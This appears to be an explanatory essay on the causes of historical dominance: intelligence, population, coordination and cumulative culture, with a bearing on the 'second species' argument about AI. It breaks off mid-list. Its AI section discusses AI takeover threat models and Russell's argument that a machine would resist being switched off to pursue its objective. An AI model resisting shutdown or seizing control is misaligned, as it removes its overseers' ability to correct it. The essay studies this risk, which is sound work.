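# Intelligence, Numbers and Coordination as Causes of Historical Dominance, and What They Imply for AI

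## Dominance and its possible causes

Dominance is the power of one species, population or society to prevail over another when their interests conflict. People now control the habitats of nearly every other large animal. *Homo sapiens* spread across Eurasia while the Neanderthals, a closely related kind of human, died out. In the sixteenth century small Spanish forces under Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Historians, economists and evolutionary biologists attribute such outcomes to individual intelligence, population size, organisation or technology, and disagree about how much each contributed.

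People who study the risks of artificial intelligence ask this question because of the well-known "second species argument", which holds that humanity's intelligence gave it power over other animals, so more intelligent machines might have power over humanity. If numbers or organisation contributed more to human dominance than individual intelligence did, the systems to worry about may be those that outnumber people and act together, rather than a few very capable ones.

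### Three kinds of dominance

The broadest kind of dominance is that of one species over those around it. In *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, the biologists Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022) use the term "ecological dominance" for cases where predators and competing species have less and less influence on how a species evolves. They think rivalry and cooperation with other humans became the main pressure on human evolution instead.

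Weight is one rough measure of human dominance. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s all wild mammals, on land and at sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals weigh about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works. The 1850s figure for wild mammals rests on limited data. Weight is also not the same as power, since cattle outweigh the humans who control them. Our World in Data puts cattle at 38% of the world's mammal biomass and humans at 36%.

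Replacement is a narrower case, in which one human population takes over the range of a close relative and the relative disappears as a separate population. Some of its genes may survive, as Neanderthal genes do in many people today. The two populations need the same food and shelter, so they compete more directly than people and whales do. Replacement does not require war, because a small, scattered population can die out through a run of bad years, whoever its neighbours are.

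Conquest happens between societies of the same species. In *Conquest*, the political theorist Yves Winter writes that the word ordinarily covers acquiring territory, overthrowing a political order and subjugating a population. In sixteenth-century Europe it also implied a claim to lawful rule, so the Dominican priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who had witnessed the Spanish invasions, refused to apply it to them. A conqueror usually wants the defeated alive, as subjects who work and pay taxes. Winter also borrows Machiavelli's distinction between founding a state and maintaining it, and the two can have different causes. A surprise attack may win a capital, but holding a country for three centuries, as Spain held Mexico, takes officials, allies and revenue.

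Psychologists and anthropologists also use "dominance" for a separate subject, the rank an individual wins within a group by force or threat. *Dominance in humans*, by Zeng and colleagues, reviews the dispute over how much that rank matters among people.

The main dates run from millions of years ago to the present:

- 9 to 6.5 million years ago: the human line separates from the line that leads to chimpanzees and bonobos, on the dating that Crespi, Flinn and Summers follow.
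- About 300,000 years ago: *Homo sapiens* appears, a date that *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* sets beside the rise from one billion people to eight billion in barely two centuries.
- About 40,000 years ago: the last Neanderthals disappear, after some thousands of years in which *Homo sapiens* had also lived in Europe.
- About 11,000 years ago: farming begins. Some 4 million people are alive, by the estimate in *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis.
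- 1510 and 1511: Portuguese fleets take the ports of Goa, in India, and Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula.
- 1519 to 1521: Cortés lands in Mexico, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, falls two years later.
- 1532 and 1533: Pizarro captures the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca and enters Cusco, the Inca capital, a year later. A remnant Inca state holds out until 1572.
- 1850s to the present: humans and their livestock go from about half of all mammal biomass to about 95%.

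### Four candidate causes

A cognitive advantage is a difference in what individuals can learn, plan or work out, apart from the knowledge they have inherited. A modern engineer can solve problems that defeated Archimedes, but this does not show that the engineer has a better brain, because the engineer was taught what Newton and others later discovered. Knowledge and skill that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent are called cumulative culture. They do not count as a cognitive advantage, even if they make the people who have them look clever to outsiders.

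Numbers are the count of individuals on a side, whether they fight, work or invent. Coordination is the ability of many individuals to act towards one goal. Institutions are the lasting rules and organisations, such as states, armies and credit, that let people who may never meet coordinate. Technology is the tools and methods a society can use, and technology transfer is their spread from one society to another by trade, capture, teaching or copying.

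Of these, only cognitive advantage is plainly a trait of individuals. A side can have a higher average, but that average is calculated from its members' individual abilities. Biologists call this kind of group trait "aggregate" and contrast it with "emergent" traits, which may have no meaning for an individual. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* gives the usual example of an emergent trait, a group's sex ratio. Numbers are also a trait of the group, though counting the members is enough to determine them.

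Coordination is a group trait in a stronger sense. An army's chain of command is made up of relations between soldiers, so it can't be calculated by averaging their individual traits, as average height can. Smaldino (2014), in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits*, argues that many of the properties that give one human group an edge over another depend on how different individuals fit together. Standard models of cooperation treat helpers as interchangeable, but people in real groups hold different roles. A gunner who is short of powder is helped more by someone who brings powder than by a second gunner.

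Technology falls between the two. One person can use a steel sword, but no one person could have invented and carried out every step of making it, from mining the ore to forging the blade. An enemy who picks up the sword can use it too, whereas institutions are harder to acquire. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of fishing crews. A crew can see the radio antenna on a rival's boat and buy one, but it cannot see a good system of bookkeeping, which may spread only because the crews without it go out of business. Institutions also spread when people move to more successful groups, as *Integrating evolutionary theory and social–ecological systems research to address the sustainability challenges* points out. A lead in weapons should therefore be shorter-lived than a lead in organisation, provided the weaker side survives long enough to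 copy the weapons.

### Why the credit has no single division

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a victory came from each cause. Where causes multiply one another, that question has no single answer, and a toy example is enough to show it. Suppose that the power of a side is the number of its people, times the ability of each, times the share of them who act together. (Tools could enter as another multiplier; leaving them out keeps the arithmetic short.)

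| Side | People | Ability per head | Share acting together | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 0.9 | 180 |
| B without its ability edge | 100 | 1 | 0.9 | 90 |
| B without its coordination edge | 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |

B wins despite being outnumbered ten to one. If B had only A's level of ability, it would lose, 90 to 100. If it kept its ability but had only A's level of coordination, it would also lose, 20 to 100. A historian would therefore be right to call either ability or coordination decisive.

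The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) illustrated the difficulty with two men building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974. If both men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man lays bricks using mortar that his partner has prepared, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar makes no sense as a measure of who did more. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, no one can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event.

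How much of B's power is attributed to ability depends on whether ability or coordination is removed first. Removing the ability edge first lowers B's power by 90, from 180 to 90, and then removing coordination lowers it by another 80, to 10. If coordination is removed first, B's power drops by 160, to 20, and removing the ability edge then lowers it by only 10. Nothing in the situation makes either order the correct one.

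In *Weighted Explanations in History*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2008) thinks historians can still weigh causes that interact. He measures a cause's strength as the effect with the cause in place minus the effect with a stated alternative in its place, with everything else unchanged. By this measure, ability and coordination are each fully responsible for whether B wins. Northcott gives the example of Waterloo, where if neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone, each was fully responsible for his defeat, even if the British had brought ten times as many men. Northcott disagrees with Lewontin less than it seems, because he still compares causes but drops the assumption Lewontin was attacking, that their strengths must add up to one whole.

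Anyone who still wants shares that add up can get them from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. B's power is 1.8 times A's, and that ratio is the product of three others: 0.1 for people, 2 for ability and 9 for coordination. In natural logarithms:

ln 1.8 = ln 0.1 + ln 2 + ln 9, or 0.59 = −2.30 + 0.69 + 2.20 (rounded)

Ability accounts for 24% of the combined advantage and coordination for 76%, while the shortage of people cancels about 80% of that advantage. This division is fair because it no longer depends on the order of subtraction, leaves no remainder, and only changes sign when the two sides are swapped. Muller's *Putting Decomposition of Energy Use and Pollution on a Firm Footing* explains that energy economists, who have to split changes in fuel use among several multiplying factors, favour a logarithmic method for much the same reasons. *The LMDI approach to decomposition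 analysis* (2005) is a practical guide to that method.

This is still only one fair division. Averaging the drops in B's power over the two orders in which the causes can be subtracted also treats them evenly, and it gives ability 29% and coordination 71%. Neither figure for ability shows that B would have lost without it.

The choice of rule matters with real data too. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones breaks down the gap in output per worker between Mexico and the United States in 2010. Mexico's output per worker was 0.338 times the American level. That ratio is the product of 0.931 for physical capital, 0.760 for education and 0.477 for productivity, which is how much an economy gets out of its inputs. Capital and education together therefore account for a factor of about 1.4 in the gap, and productivity for a factor of about 2.1. Jones divides 2.1 by the sum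 of the two factors and attributes 60% of the gap to productivity. Using logarithms instead would attribute 68% to it.

Jones also has to decide how to assign credit when one cause produces another. Higher productivity leads a country to accumulate more capital, and Jones arranges the formula so that productivity gets the credit for that extra capital; a more direct version leaves the credit with capital. Histories of dominance contain many such links, since clever people may devise better institutions and a large population may contain more inventors. Northcott warns against ranking causes by which of them produced the other. The historian A. H. M. Jones had argued that barbarian invasions mattered more than internal decay in the fall of Rome, because the decay was partly an effect of the invasions. Northcott disagrees with this reasoning because coming earlier in a chain does not make a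 cause stronger. The strength of each cause still depends on how much difference its absence would have made. That question can be asked about different periods, however. Lower ability over many generations might have left B without its institutions, while lower ability only on the day of the battle would not have affected them.

Finally, the answer depends on the opponent and on the alternative level considered for each factor. Let B face a third side, C, with 150 people of ability 1, of whom 70% act together, for a power of 105. B is unchanged and still wins. It would also win without its coordination edge, 140 to 105, but would lose without its ability edge, 90 to 105. On the logarithmic measure, ability now accounts for 73% of B's advantage and coordination for 27%, nearly the reverse of the result against A. Against A, coordination was decisive if the alternative was A's own 10%, but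 at 60% B would still have won comfortably, with 120.

Lewontin made the corresponding point about genes. A gene can account for almost none of the variation in a population either because it does little or because everyone carries the same version of it, and the statistics do not show which. Inborn intelligence is thus likely to explain little of the difference between Spaniards and Aztecs, who belong to the same species, but it could explain much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Both results could be correct.

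## The case that individual intelligence was decisive

The case for individual intelligence is strongest when comparing humans with other apes. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived less than ten million years ago, yet humans now decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. The human brain is roughly three times the size of a great ape's. Those who credit intelligence think the difference in brains came first and led to humans' other advantages.

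### The cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker builds on a 1987 proposal by John Tooby and Irven DeVore to give a full account of how this could work. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences against being eaten. Prey animals run, hide or grow armour, and plants make poisons. The animals that eat them evolve more speed, or a liver that breaks the poison down. Each of these adaptations takes many generations because it depends on helpful chance mutations.

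Humans can invent a new way to hunt within an afternoon. A hunter who understands where an animal will run can build a trap there, watch it fail and build a better one before the prey species has evolved any defense. Pinker writes that humans "develop offenses in real time", while other organisms can defend themselves "only in evolutionary time". He cites the common belief that prehistoric people caused many extinctions of large animals whenever they first entered an ecosystem.

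One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters smoked the burrow, sealed its other exits and listened at the ground for movement. They dug several holes but found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where the knot was knocking. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the ground to mark the distance. They dug there and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

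The hunt also required several men and a language, and Pinker's theory includes both. Know-how, cooperation with people outside the family and grammatical language each make the other two more valuable. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so knowledge is easy to give and valuable in trade. Coordination is part of the cognitive niche, but Pinker traces it to abilities that individuals inherit, such as a memory for who cheated whom and a capacity for grammar. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role, beyond what people ordinarily call history. Those who credit accumulated knowledge disagree with him mainly on this point.

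Some of Pinker's evidence fits their view just as well. Among hunter-gatherers, men do not produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. Pinker takes this to show that hunting depends on knowledge and that a long childhood is an investment in it. It also means that intelligence alone does not make a young man a good hunter. Pinker accepts, too, that the cognitive niche does not by itself explain science or government, so the theory explains human power over other animals better than power over empires. Without schooling, most people's exact arithmetic has stopped at "one", "two" and "many", and the rules of modern institutions do not come naturally to anyone.

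### The second species argument

Several writers on AI have taken this account of the past as a warning. According to the Oxford Martin School, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) attributes humanity's dominant position to its brain: "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." Bostrom expects humanity's fate to depend on any machine that surpasses it, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines.

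In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky answers people who think that intelligence is no match for a gun. He says they talk "as if guns had grown on trees", when human intelligence produced both guns and the money that buys them. Bostrom describes the steps in between in the book's first chapter. Better brains let people think abstractly, talk and accumulate knowledge. That knowledge led to better technology and then farming, which increased the population, and more people had more ideas. Bostrom thus treats culture and population as effects of the brain that then became causes themselves. Northcott's criticism of A. H. M. Jones implies, though, that coming first in this sequence does not make the brain the strongest cause.

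The research group AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), sets the reasoning out in steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). In slightly different words, they are:

1. When humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, humans usually get their way.
2. They get their way because they are more cognitively capable.
3. Therefore, if another "species" with superior cognitive abilities appears, people will no longer decide what happens on Earth, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost.
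4. AI will be that species.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, since people and their livestock now far outweigh wild mammals. The third step claims both that humanity would lose control and that this would be bad. Losing control is bad for humanity only if the new species wants something humanity would hate, and the history of gorillas is weak evidence about what machines will want. The AI researcher Richard Ngo therefore adds the condition that the systems "don't want to obey us". Joe Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk, likes the argument as an intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

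Pinker accepts something close to the second step but rejects the conclusion. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), quotes Pinker's complaint that fears of superintelligent AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replies that a machine with no urge to dominate will still resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its objective, whatever that is, once it is off. They disagree here about motives, and could still agree entirely about how humans came to prevail over other animals.

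The second step also depends on what "cognitive abilities" means. Being better at one task is not enough for dominance, since a calculator does arithmetic better than any person but has no power over people. If the phrase covers everything a society knows, the step is hard to deny, but it no longer shows that one very clever individual would be powerful. The argument is more interesting, and more open to doubt, if the phrase means a cognitive advantage that excludes inherited knowledge. Comparing young children with apes is one way to look for such an advantage.

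### Children and other apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The physical tasks involved keeping track of a reward as it moved, judging quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, understanding or making gestures, and following someone's gaze or guessing what they were trying to do.

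| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, average | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social tasks, average | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues tested two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should lead by a similar margin in both halves of the test. If humans evolved a special talent for learning from one another, small children should lead only in the social half. The scores fit the second prediction much better.

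Both sides cite this result. Those who credit culture point to the tie on physical tasks. They argue that if a toddler handles the physical world no better than a chimpanzee, an adult's superiority must owe a great deal to other people's teaching. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Those who credit individual intelligence point to the social tasks. Copying a solution after seeing it once is an individual ability, and the children had it before any schooling, so it counts as a cognitive advantage even though its main use is to acquire culture. This side can add that on the physical tasks the toddlers matched chimpanzees that were ten years old on average.

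The tie also depends partly on one causality task, a single trial in which the participant had to use a stick to pull in a reward. 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23% of the children. Without that trial, the children's causality score rises to 80% and the chimpanzees' falls to 63%. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind. The social gap also depends on a few trials. Social learning took up only three trials but makes up a third of the social average, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees drops from 38 points to 20.

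The battery may also miss real differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. A test that barely separates monkeys from chimpanzees could easily miss a difference between chimpanzees and toddlers. The children's large lead on the social tests is harder to dismiss, although people designed and ran the tests, and the apes may have found a human demonstrator less worth copying. Herrmann and colleagues answer that the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and that boldness did not predict social scores.

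### A general growth in capacity

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that humans differ from other primates in information capacity, not in any special talent. Information capacity is the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between systems such as those for memory, attention and learning. Cantlon and Piantadosi think a genetic increase in this capacity alone is enough to produce language, mathematics, complex tools and an understanding of other minds.

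Their evidence comes from existing experiments, many of which used material so arbitrary that evolved social instincts would not help. In one, the subject had to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects to find food. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds took 96. To tell sequences apart with the same accuracy, macaques needed 400 trials and humans needed 30. Monkeys' memories of a list of items fade about three times as fast as people's, and pigeons' memories fade about three times as fast as monkeys'.

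These comparisons do not rule out the effects of culture, since a six-year-old has had years of language and games before the test. A study of a bonobo and a child comes closer to ruling them out. Researchers trained both from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols, and the two had similar experience of language. During nine months of testing at around the age of two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, but had trouble when a sentence named two things to hand over. This is about as direct as evidence for an inborn difference gets, though it compares one child with one ape.

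Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a modest increase in memory could have large effects. A repeating AB pattern first becomes visible at ABAB, so an animal that can hold only three items in mind will never notice it, however many examples it sees. They checked this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule able to generate a given sequence. A rule is worth learning only if it is shorter than the sequence, because otherwise the learner could simply memorise the sequence. Short sequences generally had no such rule, and rules became worth learning once the learner could use more than four or five items. An analogy (dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar) also has four terms, and Cantlon and Piantadosi think many nested sentences and tool-making routines place similar demands on memory.

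Computer science has an exact result of the same kind. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could handle, however much time it has. More memory lets it solve new classes of problem. The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it is only an analogy for what happened to brains. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says that differences in degree between humans and other primates have led to differences in kind.

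Capacity would explain part of Herrmann and colleagues' result too. A learner who watches a demonstration has to keep up with someone else's pace, which takes more memory than experimenting alone. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied the first two stages of a puzzle-box solution, but the third was copied only by children aged three and four. Age is a problem for this explanation, though, because Herrmann's children were already 76 points ahead of chimpanzees on social learning at two and a half, and Cantlon and Piantadosi place the child's decisive growth in capacity between three and five. General capacity and a special bent for copying may both play a part. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, called the subject "poorly understood", and Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is still difficult to measure directly.

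The best-known evidence does not support Russell's claim that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, which he uses to show that a species can lose on one dimension of intelligence and still dominate. The evidence comes from a task in which numerals flash on a screen and the player must touch their positions in order. Chimpanzees that had practised for a year scored 65% with six numerals, against 80% for humans. With five, they were generally within the human range. Russell's point holds without the example, since nobody thinks humans must win every test to have prevailed.

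### Clever animals that do not dominate

If intelligence brings dominance, it should do so among other animals as well. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. This is partly because elephants and moths have little to fight over, but that explanation does not work for chimpanzees and leopards, the example in the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Leopards quite often kill chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are more intelligent. The essay finds no general rule that the smartest species in an area controls it, and notes that the human case is a sample of one.

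Brain measurements also support this case. *The Limits of Intelligence* in Scientific American reports that the human brain is 7.5 times as large as expected from body weight, the bottlenose dolphin's 5.3 times as large, and the ox's half as large. Dolphins are closer to humans than to oxen on this scale, but they have far less influence over other species than humans do.

The usual reply is that intelligence brings dominance only above a threshold, which humans alone have crossed, where a species can do something new that keeps adding to its power. Below that threshold, a cleverer animal only gets somewhat better at finding food. Commenters on the essay suggest that the new ability could be making weapons better than any claws, or passing on knowledge faster than it is lost. Cantlon and Piantadosi's four or five items could be another such threshold. Pinker's theory allows for something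 similar, because the ancestors of humans already had grasping hands, some meat in their diet and life in groups, which made extra intelligence worth the energy and dangerous births it required. Hands matter because an animal without them, such as a dolphin, could not make a better tool even if it thought of one.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* questions whether human intelligence is so exceptional, given that even microbes sense their surroundings and coordinate their responses. This does little to weaken the threshold argument, which requires only that humans have more of something other species already have. The lack of comparable cases is a more serious problem. Pinker concedes that *Homo sapiens* is too unusual to allow statistical tests across species, and anyone can place a threshold between the one dominant species and the rest after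 the fact.

The threshold reply defends the second step of the second species argument but weakens the third. If a lead in intelligence did little to help chimpanzees facing leopards, a machine's lead over humans might also make little difference unless it crossed some further threshold. The online essay leaves open whether such a threshold exists.

### The long delay

*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and took some 200,000 years or more to spread worldwide. In *From hominins to humans* (2011), the philosopher Kim Sterelny refers to a "major time-lag" between the first people with modern bodies and the first who behaved in modern ways. If the brain was decisive, its benefits were slow to appear. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further, claiming that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands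 of years.

Chapman's claim is too strong. Foragers without farms or cities learned to live in the Arctic with parkas, kayaks and harpoons, and according to Pinker they were wiping out large animals long before anyone built a town. But a long delay remains even if human power began with those foragers.

One reply is that modern skeletons do not prove that early *Homo sapiens* had modern minds. Pinker expects the mental adaptations to have built up gradually, so the earliest members of the species may have lacked some of them. But people everywhere have language and can learn mathematics, so a late genetic improvement in these abilities would have had to reach every living population, including those that had separated early.

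A second reply is that abilities can exist long before anyone makes full use of them. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) analyses sequences of signs made by the first hunter-gatherers of that period in Central Europe. The sequences are about as varied and unpredictable as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared a little over 5,000 years ago. They could therefore have conveyed at most about as much information, though the analysis does not show that they did. Even so, the similarity suggests that people had the capacity for something like early writing about 35,000 years before they wrote.

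A slow start followed by a late surge is also normal when each invention makes the next one easier, and it requires no change in the brain. If a people's stock of useful knowledge doubled every 10,000 years for 200,000 years, half of the final stock would date from the last 10,000 years. At the halfway point, the stock would have been about a thousandth of its final size.

This is a good argument that the brain was a necessary cause, but it concedes that human power grew through accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and accumulated very little, so a difference in brains can explain why humans rather than chimpanzees came to dominate. It cannot easily explain why humans were so much more powerful 10,000 years ago than 100,000 years earlier, when their brains were much the same. A modern brain was not always enough for survival either, since European explorers died in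 places where local foragers had lived for generations.

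## The case that accumulated knowledge and population size were decisive

In 1854 Isaac Strain, a US Navy lieutenant, led a party into the rainforest of the Isthmus of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. The 27 men were experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies, and they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. They soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke they could not make another, and their attempts at spears, weirs and canoes failed too. They tried to signal to one another with gunshots, but high-pitched sounds carry poorly through forest, so the Cuna use drums. The men fell ill from eating poisonous plants and a toad, and most stayed alive on palm nuts, whose acid dissolved their teeth. They spent 97 days in the jungle, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Top 10 real-life adventure stories*. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides and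 canoes rescued the rest.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023) retells the story in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*. Strain's men had the same kind of brain as the Cuna, and they could talk, plan and cooperate. The Cuna and two kinds of monkey could feed themselves in the forest, but Strain's men could not. Henrich concludes that people depend on knowledge built up by earlier generations, and that without it they are worse foragers than monkeys.

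Ninety-seven days is a short time to learn by experiment, though, especially for starving men. Sir John Franklin's British Arctic expedition had longer. Ice trapped its ships off King William Island, in northern Canada, in 1846, and all 129 men eventually died. The anthropologist Robert Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years. But the land supported the Inuit in small groups, and it might not have fed 129 men in one place even if they had known what the Inuit knew. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen is a more useful comparison. He spent two winters on the same island, in 1903 and 1904, and brought his crew through alive. He learned how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds from the Netsilik Inuit, though he still needed a brain capable of learning what they knew.

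### Copying and the collective brain

Pinker agrees that people learn from one another, and regards copying mainly as an easy way to spread what clever individuals have worked out. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that easy copying alone would not make a population any better at adapting. Suppose a few people copy while the rest work things out for themselves. The copiers do as well as the others with less effort, so copying spreads. Copiers then start copying other copiers, and what they learn may be out of date because conditions have changed. Copying keeps spreading until the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort. By then the average person is no better off than in a population where nobody copies.

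Copying therefore helps a population only if it adds to what the population knows. It can add knowledge if people work out the easy things themselves and copy the hard ones, or if they start from a tool that already works and improve it slightly. It can also add knowledge if people copy whoever does best, even without knowing why that person succeeds.

The kayak keel of West Greenland developed roughly as follows. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he stopped paddling to aim. He fastened a half-sunken wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him anyway. Their plates were so crude that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and the plates turned out to work there. Another fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel. Pinker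 could fairly reply that Reimer was reasoning about a problem and that somebody had to notice each improvement, but no one person designed the modern keel.

Using good judgement can even be more dangerous than following custom blindly. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The customary long leaching and toasting make it safe. A sensible cook who stopped once the bitterness had gone would slowly poison the family, because amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years.

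Henrich calls a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain", because it invents and remembers more than any member could alone. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart?* that a population's inventiveness depends on how many people it contains, how well connected they are and how differently they think. A larger population has more lucky accidents and is less likely to lose a rare skill when someone who practises it dies. Most inventions recombine ideas already in circulation, which would explain why several people so often come up with the same invention, as happened with calculus and the telephone. The same person will therefore look more creative in a larger network.

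But too much connection can slow invention, because everyone adopts the early leader and abandons alternatives that need more time to develop. Electric cars made up more than a third of American car production in 1900. Ford's Model T, launched in 1908, was cheaper and had a longer range, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

A collective brain differs from coordination because its members need not share a goal or even know that they are contributing. A large population can field more fighters, and through its collective brain it can also develop better weapons for them over generations.

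### The feedback loop

Accumulated knowledge may also explain why the human brain grew. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, start from the assumptions that larger brains are costly, that they can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps an animal survive and breed. The cost is considerable: muscle needs less than 5% of the energy that the same amount of brain tissue needs, according to a letter about the hypothesis in *Inference* (2021). The loop then runs as follows:

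1. Some individuals work out useful things for themselves, so the group contains knowledge worth copying.
2. Good copiers acquire more of it than they could have discovered alone. They leave more offspring, and selection favours better learners.
3. Copied knowledge has to be stored, so selection also favours larger brains, and a longer youth in which to fill them.
4. Larger brains hold more know-how, which feeds a larger group. A larger group offers more people to copy and more chance improvements.
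5. The next generation finds more worth learning than the last one did, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In Bostrom's sequence, better brains came first and led to culture, which led to larger populations. In Henrich's account, brains, culture and population size all drive one another. He thinks this process accounts for most of the growth of the human brain over the past two million years.

Muthukrishna and colleagues tested the logic in a simulation of 50 groups, each starting with 10 individuals, over 200,000 generations. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated species that learned mainly from others and 0.42 among those that learned mainly alone. In real primates it is between 0.48 and 0.61. The simulation shows that the loop could have worked, and the primate data give some support to the idea that it did. That support is not decisive, because the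 older "social brain" hypothesis, which holds that large brains evolved to handle the complications of group life, predicts a similar pattern in primates.

### Why most species never start

Most of the simulated species ended up learning mainly by themselves, despite the benefits of this loop. A large brain helps only if it holds knowledge, and in the simulation the risk from brain size rises with the square of that size. Without any knowledge, an individual with a brain of 50 units has a 25% chance of dying before it reproduces, and one with a brain of 100 units is certain to. A child born with a larger brain than its parents cannot fill the extra space by copying them, and a talent for copying is useless where nobody knows anything worth copying. The first individuals to move towards the human way of life would therefore tend to leave fewer offspring than their ordinary neighbours. Henrich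 calls this a "fitness valley", a stretch of evolution in which each step does more harm than good.

Some simulated species made the transition to social learning. It helped if copying was accurate, if a little knowledge gave access to a lot of food, and if the species' ancestors were already good at learning alone. It also helped if reproduction was spread across many individuals. When a few individuals had nearly all the offspring, selection quickly produced large-brained animals that learned alone and varied too little to take up social learning. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, built a separate simulation and also found that the runaway process needs a minimum level of both individual and social learning to begin.

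These starting conditions include individual intelligence. Henrich accepts that cognition played a part but thinks that a change in ecology, without any special mutation, made cumulative culture possible. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, instead credit the foraging life, in which people divided up tasks, moved often between camps and lived among unrelated people whom they could learn from. They also write that the adaptive reasons for human cumulative culture "remain unclear". The question is still open, and *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, covers the cultural account alongside rivals that stress grassland, long-distance running or scheming within groups.

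### Henrich's model of skill loss

Accumulated knowledge can also shrink. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but could not make them. They went without them for some 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back, as Boyd and colleagues recount.

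Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, showed how a skill could drain away with no such disaster, simply because too few people were learning it. He devised the model to explain the loss of tools in prehistoric Tasmania. It uses these quantities:

- N is the number of people learning the skill.
- z̄ is their average skill, and z_h is the skill of the best among them.
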